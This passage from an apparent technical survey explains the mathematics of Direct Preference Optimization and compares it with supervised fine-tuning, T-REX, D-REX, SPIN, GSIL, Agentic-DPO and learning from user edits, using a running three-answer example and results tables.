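P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. In the running example, the good answer beats the bad one in 73% of comparisons, and the mediocre answer beats the bad one in 62%.

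Now substitute the expression for the reward. Both rewards contain the same term β log Z(x), so the subtraction removes it:

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ( β log( π\*(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x) ) − β log( π\*(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x) ) ).

Finally, put the policy being trained in place of π\* and make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For N pairs, each with a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, the loss is

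L_DPO(π) = −(1/N) Σ log σ( β log( π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x) ) − β log( π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x) ) ).

Each pair requires four probabilities, one for each answer under each of the two models. The reference model never changes, so a developer can compute its probabilities once and store them, which Lambert says halves peak memory use.

In the running example, the ideal policy at β = 1 multiplies the good answer's probability by 1.37 and the bad answer's by 0.50. The logarithms of these factors differ by 1, which equals the difference in reward, so the good answer's predicted win rate is 73%, the same as its win rate with the judges. If unlimited comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry model and link all the answers to one another, this policy is the only minimum of the loss.

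Under the conditions just stated, DPO's target is π\*, because the expected loss is lowest only when every predicted win rate equals the true one. *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) claims to prove that the target differs from π\*, which can be true only if one of those conditions is dropped.

DPO does not need the zero point of the reward scale, which comparisons do not reveal. Rafailov and colleagues show that adding the same amount to all rewards for a prompt changes neither the judges' choices nor the ideal policy. They also show that any reward function can be written as β log(π/π_ref) after such a shift, so DPO loses no generality by using this form. Reward weighting, by contrast, lost nearly all its benefit when 9 was added to every reward.

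### What a training step does

The quantity r̂(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) is the policy's implicit reward for an answer. In terms of r̂, and leaving out x, the gradient of the loss is

∇L_DPO = −(β/N) Σ σ( r̂(y⁻) − r̂(y⁺) ) [ ∇log π(y⁺) − ∇log π(y⁻) ].

Training moves against this gradient, so each pair pushes the preferred answer's probability up and the rejected answer's down. The factor in front of the bracket is the probability, according to the implicit reward, that the judge would have chosen the rejected answer. It starts at 0.5 because the policy starts at the reference, where every implicit reward is zero. It falls to about 0.05 when the preferred answer's implicit reward is 3 higher than the rejected answer's, and rises to about 0.95 when it is 3 lower. Pairs that the policy already ranks correctly by a wide margin have little influence. Rafailov and colleagues found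 that leaving out this factor could make a language model's output degenerate.

When judges disagree about the same two answers, their votes push the policy in opposite directions. In the running example, 73% of the votes push it toward the good answer over the bad one, and 27% push it the other way. When the good answer's implicit reward is higher by 1, the factor is 0.27 for the majority's votes and 0.73 for the minority's, so the two pushes are equal and training stops.

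### What the rejected answers add

A simpler way to use comparisons is to run SFT on the preferred answers and discard the rest. Suppose 100 pairs contain answers drawn at random from the data policy, and the judges follow the Bradley-Terry model. The table gives the expected counts.

| | Appearances | Preferred | Rejected | Share preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 100 | 59 | 41 | 59% |
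| Mediocre answer | 40 | 19 | 21 | 48% |
| Bad answer | 60 | 22 | 38 | 36% |

SFT on the preferred answers has a return of 0.689, compared with 0.6 for the data policy and 0.766 for DPO at β = 1. The SFT policy also gives the bad answer more often than the mediocre one. The bad answer usually loses, but the demonstrators gave it so often that it still has more total wins than the mediocre answer. Including the rejected answers makes its low win rate visible, because they show how often each answer lost.

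SFT on preferred answers is a form of quality-weighted SFT that weights each answer by its chance of beating a random answer from the data. These weights are 0.59, 0.48 and 0.36, so the good answer counts only 1.65 times as much as the bad one. Even if judges always recognised the better answer, the return would be only 0.83. DPO can achieve a higher return because it uses the comparisons to estimate differences in reward, and β determines how strongly the policy favours answers with higher estimated reward.

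If the model starts at the data policy and the pairs are also sampled from that policy, the first steps of SFT and DPO point in exactly the same direction. SFT stops when the model gives each answer as often as that answer won, while DPO continues until its implicit rewards match the judges' win rates.

Rafailov and colleagues tried both methods on summaries of Reddit posts, starting from a model already fine-tuned on human-written summaries. Further SFT on the preferred summaries did not significantly improve the model. With GPT-4 as judge, the DPO model's summaries beat the human-written ones about 61% of the time.

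The two methods can also work in sequence. When the pairs came from an unknown model, Rafailov and colleagues first ran SFT on the preferred answers and used the resulting model as DPO's reference policy. In the running example, this extra step raises the ideal return at β = 1 from 0.766 to 0.826, because DPO then starts from a better policy.

### What β trades away

The ideal policy moves further from the reference as β gets smaller. The table shows this for the running example, with the data policy as the reference.

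| β | Good | Mediocre | Bad | Return | KL divergence from the data policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.540 | 0.195 | 0.265 | 0.637 | 0.004 |
| 1 | 0.683 | 0.166 | 0.151 | 0.766 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.814 | 0.120 | 0.066 | 0.874 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | 0.997 | 0.003 | 0.00003 | 0.999 | 0.68 |

If we could recover the rewards exactly from the comparisons, a very small β would always give the highest return. But the formula divides reward differences by β, so a small β also magnifies errors in them. Suppose the bad answer consistently fools the judges, who choose as if it were worth 1.1. The true return is then 0.59 at β = 1 and 0.38 at β = 0.1. Both are below the data policy's 0.6, but the larger β loses very little because it keeps the policy close to the reference.

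A small β also reduces variety, because it takes probability away from answers that are only slightly worse than the best. If an answer's reward is 0.1 below the best, its probability relative to the best answer falls from its reference level by 63% at β = 0.1 and by almost 100% at β = 0.01. Answers with equal rewards keep their reference proportions at any β, so DPO does not favour one of two equally good wordings.

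A large β makes it hard to raise the probability of a rare answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the penalty as applying when the policy gives more probability to answers that were unlikely under the reference. Suppose the running example again has a fourth answer worth 1.5, and the reference gives it once in 1,000 attempts. The ideal policy gives it 0.2% of the time at β = 1 and 23% of the time at β = 0.1. Training on comparisons can therefore produce a policy that is better than the expert. But, as with quality weighting, an answer that the reference never gives still has zero probability after training.

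The right value of β also depends on how consistent the judges are. If they chose as though every reward difference were twice as large, DPO at β = 1 would learn the policy that the table lists for β = 0.5. Lambert notes that the best value depends on the model and the data.

Rafailov and colleagues measured the trade-off by training GPT-2-large, a small language model, to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. They varied β from 0.05 to 5 for DPO and the target KL divergence for PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF. DPO earned the highest reward at every divergence from the reference, even when PPO had access to the true reward. Since both methods have the same objective, the difference reflects how well each one optimised it.

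### The same target as exponential weighting

If the reference is the data policy, the formula for π\* is also the formula for SFT with weights exp(r/β), so the returns of 0.766, 0.874 and 0.999 apply to both methods. *DRIFT* (2026) describes the same equivalence for whole trajectories. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) interprets the formula as Bayesian updating, with the reference as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence.

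The equivalence depends on where the demonstrations come from. If they come from a policy p that differs from the reference, the weight has to correct for the difference, as *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) shows. The weight that reproduces π\* is

w(x, y) = exp(r(x, y)/β) · π_ref(y | x) / p(y | x).

For example, if a developer skips SFT and runs DPO from a base model that gives each of the three answers equally often, the ideal return at β = 1 is 0.660. Exponential weighting of the original demonstrations still gives 0.766, because it starts from the demonstrators' proportions, in which the good answer is the most common.

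DPO's ideal solution does not depend on how often each pair appears, as long as chains of pairs connect all the answers. The same comparisons can therefore be used with different reference policies without correcting for where the answers came from.

Exponential weighting and DPO also need different information. Su and colleagues order methods with this kind of target by what they match, which can be the policy itself, the reward of each answer, the difference between two rewards, or the probability that a judge prefers one answer to the other. Each needs less information about reward than the one before. Exponential weighting matches the policy, so it needs the most. DPO matches preferences, so it needs the least, although it also needs a second answer to the same prompt.

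With limited data and a small β, a few high-scoring demonstrations can dominate weighted SFT. In DPO, the factor on each pair never exceeds 1, but inferring a reward difference from yes-or-no choices takes many comparisons. For example, if the true difference is 1, the good answer should beat the bad one in an average of 7.3 out of 10 comparisons. If it wins 8, the estimated difference is 1.39.

Weighted SFT and DPO also differ when the model cannot represent π\*. Weighted SFT minimises KL(π\* ‖ π), so it heavily penalises a model that gives almost no probability to an answer that is likely under π\*. DPO fits only the relative changes in probability within the recorded pairs, so its loss does not directly constrain answers outside them.

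### An implicit reward in supervised fine-tuning

The formula r̂ = β log(π/π_ref) applies to an SFT model as well as to a DPO model. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, conclude that both methods fit an implicit reward, SFT to demonstrations and DPO to comparisons.

Their derivation starts from a policy that should match the demonstrators while staying close to the reference. It minimises a measure of the distance between policy and demonstrators, plus β KL(π ‖ π_ref). A standard transformation turns this into a search over reward functions, in which a function called the convex conjugate represents the chosen distance. Wang and colleagues choose total variation distance and use the conjugate f\*(t) = t. For a single-step problem with data policy p, the search then maximises

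Σ p(y) r(y) − β log Z.

Because r(y) − β log Z equals β log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ), this is the same as maximising Σ p(y) log π(y), which is the SFT objective.

The conjugate is the weak step in the proof. Wang and colleagues cite *f-GAN* (2016) for it, but that paper gives f\*(t) = t only for t between −1/2 and 1/2, and *Dual RL* (2023) notes that the conjugate is infinite outside this range. The proof starts with the matching limit on the reward but later drops it.

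Dropping the limit changes the optimal policy. Suppose every demonstration gives the good answer, the reference gives all three answers equally often, and β = 1. The policy that minimises total variation distance plus the KL penalty gives the good answer with probability 0.58, whereas SFT gives it with probability 1. Without the limit, the conjugate represents a distance that is zero for a perfect match and infinite for anything else. The policy must therefore copy the demonstrators exactly, and the KL penalty has no effect.

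In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) derive a similar equivalence without total variation. They start from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from observed behaviour, and state the linear conjugate as an assumption. The mathematical link between SFT and an implicit reward therefore holds despite the error in the other derivation. But any policy has an implicit reward if the policy and the reference both give every answer some probability, so having one is not evidence that a policy has learned which answers are good.

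In the running example, with β = 1 and a reference that gives each answer equally often, the SFT model's implicit rewards are 0.41 for the good answer, −0.51 for the mediocre one and −0.11 for the bad one. The bad answer ranks above the mediocre one because more demonstrators gave it. If experts supply only 10% of the data, the implicit rewards become −0.29, −0.11 and 0.30, the reverse of the true order. In both cases, the differences between DPO's implicit rewards would be correct, provided the judges follow the Bradley-Terry model.

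An implicit reward can still be useful when the demonstrations are good. Li, Vu and colleagues compared a fine-tuned model with a copy saved halfway through training and used the change in each token's log-probability as its reward. When they altered one number in an arithmetic answer to create a mistake, the reward was low at exactly that number. Reinforcement learning with this reward improved four models beyond ordinary SFT. However, their demonstrations came from strong language models. If many of the demonstrations were bad, the same reward could reinforce the bad answers.

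Wang and colleagues also recommended a smaller learning rate for SFT, because the SFT loss contains nothing to keep the model near its starting point. When they cut the rate for Mistral-7B, a language model, to a twentieth of its usual value, the model's score after DPO rose from 15.6% to 21.5% on AlpacaEval 2, an instruction-following test. This result does little to confirm the theory, because smaller updates could help for reasons unrelated to an implicit reward.

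SFT and DPO can conflict even though they share a mathematical form. When Wang and colleagues alternated stages of SFT and DPO, the score on the same test reached 13.3% after the third DPO stage and fell to 5.1% after the next SFT stage. A fourth DPO stage did not restore the earlier score. Such a conflict is unsurprising, because SFT trains the policy to give answers in the same proportions as the demonstrators, while DPO trains it to favour the answers that judges prefer.

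### The lowest loss on a fixed set of pairs

Many preference datasets contain only one pair of answers per prompt and one judge's choice between them. On such data, SFT on the preferred answers and DPO have very different minima. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (Yin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) shows that the SFT loss reaches zero only if the preferred answer's probability reaches 1. The DPO loss approaches zero whenever the rejected answer's probability becomes negligible compared with the preferred answer's, even if the preferred answer is improbable.

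In one example, the reference model gives three answers probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, and a judge prefers the first to the second. A policy that gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0 and 0.8 has a DPO loss of zero. The preferred answer has fallen from 0.3 to 0.2, and most of the probability is on an answer that no judge has seen.

In the running example, suppose the only pair is one in which the good answer beat the bad one. SFT on the preferred answer gives a return of 1. DPO reaches zero loss however the policy splits all its probability between the good and mediocre answers, as long as the good one gets some, so its return can be anything from just above 0.5 to 1. If the mediocre answer had beaten the bad one instead, SFT would give a return of 0.5, while DPO could give anything from 0.5 to almost 1.

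No choice of β removes this freedom. Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from an objective with a KL penalty, but the DPO loss has no separate penalty term. Opposing votes on the same pair of responses would keep the implicit reward difference finite. With only one vote, the loss keeps falling as the difference grows.

The course of training determines which minimum the policy approaches. In a tabular policy, which has a separate adjustable score for each answer, DPO raises the preferred answer's score, lowers the rejected answer's by the same amount and leaves the third unchanged, so the preferred answer eventually has nearly all the probability. In a neural network, the same update also changes the scores of other answers, and the preferred answer can lose probability, as Yin and colleagues observed in code-writing models.

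They suggest that this freedom matters less when the preferred answer is already as good as possible, for example when a program only has to pass its tests. SFT on the preferred programs should then be enough. If the goal is a fast program, one faster than either in the pair may exist. DPO leaves probability free to move to it, but the loss on a single pair does not favor it over a slower program also outside the pair.

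## Making preference pairs from demonstrations

Most demonstration datasets have only one answer per prompt, so developers who want to use DPO have to build the preference pairs themselves. They can use scores, rank whole demonstrations, or pair each demonstration with an answer from the model. A model's draft and a user's correction of it also make a pair.

One formula covers several of these constructions. Let π⁺ be the distribution of the preferred answers and π⁻ that of the rejected ones, and suppose the two answers in a pair are independent. A pair that prefers y₁ to y₂ then has probability π⁺(y₁)π⁻(y₂), and the opposite pair has probability π⁺(y₂)π⁻(y₁). The DPO loss is lowest when the policy's predicted odds equal the ratio of these two numbers, which gives

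π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) ( π⁺(y | x) / π⁻(y | x) )^(1/β),

where ∝ means that the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. DPO raises the probability of answers that are more common on the preferred side than on the rejected side, whatever the reason.

### Pairing answers by score

If a prompt has several scored answers, the simplest rule pairs the best with the worst, while another pairs the best with a random choice from the rest. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) compares these rules and argues that the quality of the preferred answers limits what DPO can achieve. When β = 1 and the rejected answers come from the reference policy, the formula above reduces to π = π⁺, so DPO only reproduces the preferred answers.

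In the running example, the best of four answers from the data policy is the good one 94% of the time. SFT on these best answers gives a return of 0.965, and so does DPO at β = 1 with fresh samples from the data policy as the rejected answers. At β = 0.5, DPO's return rises to 0.996. The limit is therefore strict only at β = 1, and a smaller β can give the policy a higher return than the answers it learned from.

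A preference label records which score was higher but not by how much. *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization* (2025), a paper on image generators, gives the example of four images with scores of 0.9, 0.1, 0.07 and 0.05. The first image is clearly better than the second, while the last two are almost equal, but both pairs get the same kind of label. If each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the last two images would be in the wrong order 44% of the time, and the first two almost never.

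In the paper's experiment, a reward model scored four images per prompt, which gave six possible pairs. DPO learned fastest and ended with the best results when it used only the pair with the largest difference in score. It improved slowly on the pairs with the smallest difference, and using all six gave intermediate results. However, the pair with the largest difference always contains the highest-scoring image, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of a wide gap from that of a better preferred image. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* considers the quality of the preferred image more important.

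If labels always favour the higher score, β also no longer controls how much a difference in score changes the policy. In the running example, such labels push the ideal policy towards always giving the good answer at any β, even if the mediocre answer is worth 0.99. This does no harm if the scores are right. If they may be wrong, a developer can choose each label at random with the Bradley-Terry probability. An answer scored 0.9 then beats one scored 0.1 in 69% of labels, and an answer scored 0.07 beats one scored 0.05 in 50.5%. With enough such labels, DPO has the same target as exponential weighting.

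### Ranking whole demonstrations

Before DPO, robotics researchers used ranked demonstrations to learn a reward that might remain accurate for behaviour better than the best demonstration. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced one such method, T-REX. It trains a neural network to assign a reward to each situation, using the Bradley-Terry model to adjust these rewards until higher-ranked demonstrations have higher totals. It then uses reinforcement learning to search for a policy that maximises the learned reward. This search requires interaction with the environment, so T-REX is not an offline method.

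The learned reward can extend beyond the data because it depends on features of the situation. If faster runs always rank higher, the network may assign an even higher reward to a run faster than any in the data. Suppose in the running example the bad answer cites no sources, the mediocre one cites one and the good one cites two. A reward learned from this ranking might be higher still for a fourth answer with three citations. That would be correct only if the citations improved the answer rather than padding it.

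On Atari games, T-REX learned from 12 demonstrations by partly trained agents, ranked by their true scores. It beat the best demonstration in seven of eight games. In Breakout, for example, it scored 221 points, compared with 32 for the best demonstration. The exception was Hero, where it scored 0 and the best demonstration scored 13,235. A high score did not always mean the learned reward had extrapolated well. In Q\*bert, the learned reward matched the true one poorly, but the policy still scored 32,346 by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge.

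In a simulated walking task, T-REX tolerated about 15% of pairs being in the wrong order. When online workers ranked the Atari demonstrations instead, their rankings were 63% to 88% accurate, but T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games.

D-REX, introduced in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019), doesn't need anyone to rank the demonstrations. It first trains a policy to imitate the demonstrator, then runs that policy while replacing a growing share of its actions with random ones. It ranks runs with fewer random actions higher, and T-REX learns a reward from this ranking. The method assumes that the demonstrator does better than a random policy and that the imitating policy gets worse as more of its actions are random.

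They also prove a sufficient condition for beating the demonstrator. If the learned reward is wrong by at most e in any situation, and γ is the factor by which each step's reward counts less than the previous one's, the condition is

V(optimal) − V(demonstrator) > ε_Φ + 2e/(1 − γ),

where ε_Φ measures how far the situations the learned policy reaches differ from those the optimal policy reaches. With γ = 0.99 and e = 0.01, the last term is 2 points, on a scale where the highest possible return is 100 if each step earns up to 1. The guarantee thus applies only to demonstrators with enough room for improvement.

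D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks. It failed on Pong, where it averaged −9.5 while the demonstrator averaged 3.7. These results, like those for T-REX, come from the best of three training runs, so a typical run would do worse.

On mixed data, D-REX effectively ranks answers by how common they are. Adding noise to the data policy in the running example makes the good answer rarer and the other two more common. The mediocre answer gains the most, so it ranks below the bad one under the inferred reward. The good answer still ranks first, so a policy that maximises this reward has a return of 1. If experts supply only 10% of the data, the bad answer ranks first and the return is 0. The data policy's own return is then 0.4, less than the 0.5 from random guessing, so the method's assumption fails.

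### Preferring the demonstration to the model's own answer

The remaining approach treats each demonstration as the preferred answer and the model's own answer to the same prompt as the rejected one, so it needs neither scores nor rankings. It is not strictly offline, because the model generates new samples during training, but it needs no new feedback.

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced this method for language models as SPIN, which starts from an SFT model. In each round, the current model answers the prompts in the dataset, and the DPO loss trains a new model to prefer the demonstrations to those answers. The current model is also the reference policy. The new model becomes the current model in the next round.

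Chen and colleagues tested SPIN on a 7-billion-parameter model with 50,000 prompts from its original SFT dataset. Over four rounds, the model's average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 63.2, with smaller gains each round, while further epochs of SFT added less than one point. After two rounds of SPIN, it scored higher than a model trained with DPO on about 62,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4. The demonstrations came from a stronger OpenAI model, so most of them were probably better than the answers they were paired with.

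Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Leverage Demonstration Data in Alignment for Large Language Model?*, found that SPIN can lower the probability of the demonstrations, because its loss depends only on the difference between the two answers. Their alternative, GSIL, classifies each answer separately as a demonstration or a model sample. Its loss for one demonstration y and one sample y′ is

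−log σ( f(y) ) − log( 1 − σ( f(y′) ) ), where f(y) = β log( π(y | x) / π_t(y | x) ) + γ.

Here π_t is the current model and γ is an adjustable constant that gives the demonstrations more weight. On the GSM8K math problems, SFT scored 28.1%, SPIN 28.6% and GSIL 31.8%. On a coding test, the scores were 26.8%, 31.7% and 36.6%. The demonstrations were the preferred answers from a preference dataset, so judges had already removed the worse answer in each pair.

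*SPACE* (2025) also replaces the difference with separate classification to make SPIN more stable, and keeps the data distribution as its target. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, train a separate reward model on demonstrations and model samples, but assume the demonstrations are expert quality. Such a reward model may learn to recognise the source of an answer instead of its quality. Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *InverseRLignment*, warn that reinforcement learning can exploit a reward model built naively in this way.

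### Agentic-DPO

*Agentic-DPO* (Chen and Yuille, 2026) applies the same idea to agents, which are language models that complete tasks by taking actions such as calling a program or clicking a button. Each pair compares one action with another in the same situation. For example, the expert may look up a customer by name and postcode where the model would probably search for an order.

Training starts with SFT on the expert's trajectories, and the resulting model becomes the reference policy. In each of five rounds, the current model proposes four actions at each selected step of an expert trajectory. The method discards invalid proposals and those equivalent to the expert's action, then uses the most probable of the rest as the rejected action in the preference pair. It never carries out the proposed actions. The loss is the DPO loss plus half the SFT loss, and a lower β for longer actions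 keeps them from dominating.

Two actions may differ in format as well as substance, so Chen and Yuille show the same decision in several formats, for example with different tool names, and always use the same format for both actions in a pair. They also insert an earlier mistake and its correction into the history of some examples.

The table gives success rates in percent for a 9-billion-parameter model. StableToolBench tests the use of software tools, τ-bench retail simulates customer service for a shop, and Mind2Web tests actions on web pages. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that collects new attempts during training.

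| | StableToolBench | τ-bench retail | Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 78.5 | 21.7 | 45.6 |
| SFT with varied formats | 92.2 | 23.8 | 52.4 |
| DFT | 93.0 | 33.0 | 55.6 |
| GRPO | 88.6 | 40.0 | not tested |
| Agentic-DPO | 94.1 | 41.4 | 64.4 |

Most of the improvement on StableToolBench comes from the varied formats. The comparisons matter much more on τ-bench, where Agentic-DPO does about as well as GRPO. An Agentic-DPO training step takes 1.6 times as long as an SFT step, compared with 13.6 times for GRPO. Mind2Web measures agreement with recorded actions, so its results are good evidence of better imitation but weaker evidence of better decisions.

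Agentic-DPO relies on both the initial SFT and the SFT term in its preference training. Without the initial SFT, a 2-billion-parameter model scored zero on StableToolBench because its actions were in an invalid format. Without the SFT term, it scored 72.5% instead of 90.9%. Agentic-DPO learns only from situations in the expert's trajectories, so it cannot correct mistakes the model makes after leaving those trajectories.

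### When the preferred answer is the worse one

All three benchmarks come with expert actions that count as correct. With mixed demonstrators, a demonstration may be worse than the model's answer and still be labeled as preferred. These labels become less accurate as the model improves. If the model in the running example has learned the data policy, the demonstration is better than the model's sample in 31% of pairs, worse in 31% and the same in 38%. If the model gives the good answer 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time, the demonstration is better in only 6% of pairs and worse in 46.5%.

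Chen, Deng and colleagues prove that, if each round of SPIN finds the lowest loss, the next model is

π_{t+1}(y | x) ∝ π_t(y | x) ( p(y | x) / π_t(y | x) )^(1/β),

where p is the data policy. This is the earlier formula with demonstrations as the preferred answers and the current model as both the reference and the source of rejected answers. When π_t equals p, nothing changes. The table shows the returns at β = 2 for a model that starts by guessing and for the model that starts with 90% good answers.

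| Rounds of SPIN | Starts by guessing | Starts with 90% good answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.66 |

Both models approach 0.6, the same ceiling as SFT. At β = 1, they would reach it in one round. At β = 0.5, the model that starts by guessing would overshoot to 0.71, return to guessing in the next round, and keep alternating between the two. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of demonstrations limits SPIN's performance, and *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) reaches the same conclusion by treating SPIN as imitation learning.

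Xiao and colleagues show that GSIL minimises the KL divergence from the model to the data policy, whereas SFT minimises it in the opposite direction. A model that can represent the data policy therefore has the same optimum under both methods. GSIL may make a more limited model concentrate on the most common answers, which, as with DFT, helps only if those answers are good.

Agentic-DPO behaves differently because it rejects the most probable alternative to the demonstrated answer. In the running example, the good answer is the most common, so it is usually rejected when the demonstration shows another answer. Starting from the data policy, every 100 demonstrations produce about 19 pairs that prefer the mediocre answer to the good one and only 9 that prefer the good one. At β = 0.1, the DPO loss alone would move almost all the probability to the mediocre answer, for a return of about 0.5.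 The SFT term would pull the policy back towards the data policy. Chen and Yuille prove that their rule initially moves the model towards the expert only when the expert always takes the same action in a given situation, a condition that mixed demonstrators do not meet.

### The information that pairs must add

No rule for choosing rejected answers can reliably solve this problem if it uses only the demonstrations and the model's samples. If the rewards of the good and bad answers in the running example were swapped, the demonstrations would be the same, so the method would produce the same pairs and learn the same policy. If this policy gives the three answers probabilities g, m and b, its return is g + 0.5m under the original rewards and b + 0.5m under the swapped ones, and these add up to 1. The data policy's returns are 0.6 and 0.4, so any method with a return above 0.6 in the first case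 must have a return below 0.4 in the second, by the same amount.

DPO can therefore be relied on to do better than the mixture only if its pairs contain information about quality that the demonstrations lack. Scores and human rankings provide such information, since swapping the rewards would change them and the pairs built from them. D-REX instead assumes that the demonstrators are better than random, which rules out the swapped rewards.

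Telling good behaviour from bad may take only a small amount of information. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, use datasets that record who supplied each demonstration but not how skilled they are. They assume that all demonstrators mix the same good and bad behaviour in different proportions, as the two groups in the running example do. A classifier trained to predict who supplied each action can separate the two kinds of behaviour but can't identify which is good. A single question to an expert can settle that. They then use the resulting scores as rewards for reinforcement learning. In simulated control tasks, this worked about as well as training on only the optimal demonstrations, even when each demonstrator acted optimally just 5% to 15% of the time.

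## Guarantees for SFT and DPO on the same imperfect data

When a user corrects a model's draft, the corrected text is a demonstration for SFT, and the user's preference for it over the draft is data for DPO. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) compares the theoretical guarantees for each method on such data. The users it considers improve drafts but don't always perfect them, so the edited texts vary in quality. The amount of editing also works as a score for the draft, which makes a third method possible.

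### A model of the user

Each record contains a prompt x, a draft y from the reference policy and the user's edited version y′, which may be identical to the draft. The probability that the user turns y into y′ is q(y′ | x, y). The edit cost c(x, y) is the average edit distance between a draft and the user's final version, and its negative plays the role of the reward. The target policy is then the one from the derivation of DPO:

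π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(−c(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Misra and colleagues make two assumptions about the user. The first, which they call the balance equation, is

q(y′ | x, y) / q(y | x, y′) = π\*(y′ | x) / π\*(y | x).

If the target policy produces y′ three times as often as y, the user must be three times as likely to change y into y′ as to change y′ into y. The second assumption is that the user turns any draft into the target policy's most probable answer with probability at least γ(x) > 0.

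The balance equation makes edits behave like the choices of a Bradley-Terry judge. Two answers y and y′ can form a pair because the model wrote y and the user changed it to y′, or because the reverse happened. The odds of the first case are

π_ref(y | x) q(y′ | x, y) / ( π_ref(y′ | x) q(y | x, y′) ) = exp( (c(x, y) − c(x, y′))/β ),

which are the Bradley-Terry odds for a reward of −c/β.

This condition is demanding because it requires users to sometimes undo every kind of edit they make. Someone who corrects a wrong date will not put the error back. The balance equation would then require the target policy never to give the wrong date, but the formula for π\* gives some probability to every draft the reference policy can write.

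In the running example, suppose the data policy writes the drafts and the target is the ideal policy at β = 1, which has probabilities of 0.683, 0.166 and 0.151 and a return of 0.766. Half the time, the user replaces the draft with an answer drawn from the target, and otherwise the user keeps the draft. This behaviour satisfies the balance equation, and γ is 0.34. Even this helpful user turns about 7.5% of good drafts into bad answers.

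### The error that SFT keeps

In the example, an edited answer is good with probability 0.59, mediocre with probability 0.18 and bad with probability 0.23. SFT on unlimited edits learns these proportions and has a return of 0.683, halfway between the drafts' 0.6 and the target's 0.766. If the user replaced only a tenth of the drafts, the return would be 0.617.

The general result follows from the second assumption. With probability γ, the user produces the same answer whatever the draft was, so only the remaining 1 − γ of the outcome can depend on the draft. Editing therefore reduces the total variation distance to the target by at least the factor 1 − γ. Misra and colleagues add the error from estimating the edited distribution with n edits. With probability at least 1 − δ, the SFT policy falls short of the target by at most order

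(c_max + V_max) [ √( log(|Π|/δ) / n ) + (1 − γ) D(π_ref, π\*) ].

Here c_max is the largest possible edit cost, and |Π| is again the size of the policy class. D is the total variation distance between the reference and target policies, averaged over prompts, and γ takes its smallest value over all prompts. V_max limits the implicit rewards β log(π/π_ref), which must lie within V_max/2 of zero for every policy in Π. The bound needs this limit because the shortfall includes the KL penalty as well as the edit cost, and the KL penalty could otherwise be infinite.

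As in the bound for pooled demonstrations, only the first term shrinks with more data. The second falls only if the original model is closer to the target or users correct it more thoroughly. In the example, D is 0.183 and (1 − γ)D is 0.12, which is somewhat more than the true remaining distance of 0.09.

A single prompt that users never correct properly would set γ to zero. Misra and colleagues therefore give an alternative second term, which is √D times the root mean square of 1 − γ(x). Suppose γ(x) is 0.9 on 99% of prompts and close to zero on the rest, and D is 0.25. The original term is then about 0.25, and the alternative is about 0.07.

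If users also edited the new model's drafts, another round of SFT would bring it closer to the target. In the example, three rounds give returns of 0.683, 0.724 and 0.745. Misra and colleagues analyse such a procedure, but a fixed dataset allows only the first round.

### What DPO needs instead

In the running example, the user changes bad drafts into good answers 2.7 times as often as the reverse. DPO learns the correct difference in reward from this ratio, so with unlimited edits it reaches the target's return of 0.766. The ratio and the result stay the same even if the user replaces only a tenth of the drafts.

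The theorem accordingly has no term for the user's thoroughness. It states that DPO comes within ε of the target, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of edits is at least of order

C log(|Π|/δ) / ( β² σ′(−V_max)² ε² ).

Besides the balance equation, this result requires realisability for the target policy and a finite coverage coefficient C. C depends on the average error in each policy's implicit reward differences, measured on two sets of answer pairs. The target policy supplies one answer in every pair. The other answer comes from the policy being tested in the first set and from the reference policy in the second. C is the largest ratio of the first error to the second over all policies in Π. It is large if some policy has a small error on pairs with the reference policy's answers but a large error on pairs with its own.

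The factor σ′(−V_max) is the slope of the logistic function at −V_max, and the required number of edits grows with the inverse square of this slope:

| V_max | 1/σ′(−V_max)² |
|---|---|
| 0 | 16 |
| 1 | 26 |
| 2 | 91 |
| 5 | 22,600 |
| 10 | 485 million |

The factor grows so fast because a comparison gives little information about the size of a large difference in reward. When two answers differ by 5, the better one wins 99.3% of the time, and when they differ by 6, it wins 99.8%. Distinguishing these cases takes many comparisons. A difference of 1 is easy to tell from no difference because the win rates are 73% and 50%.

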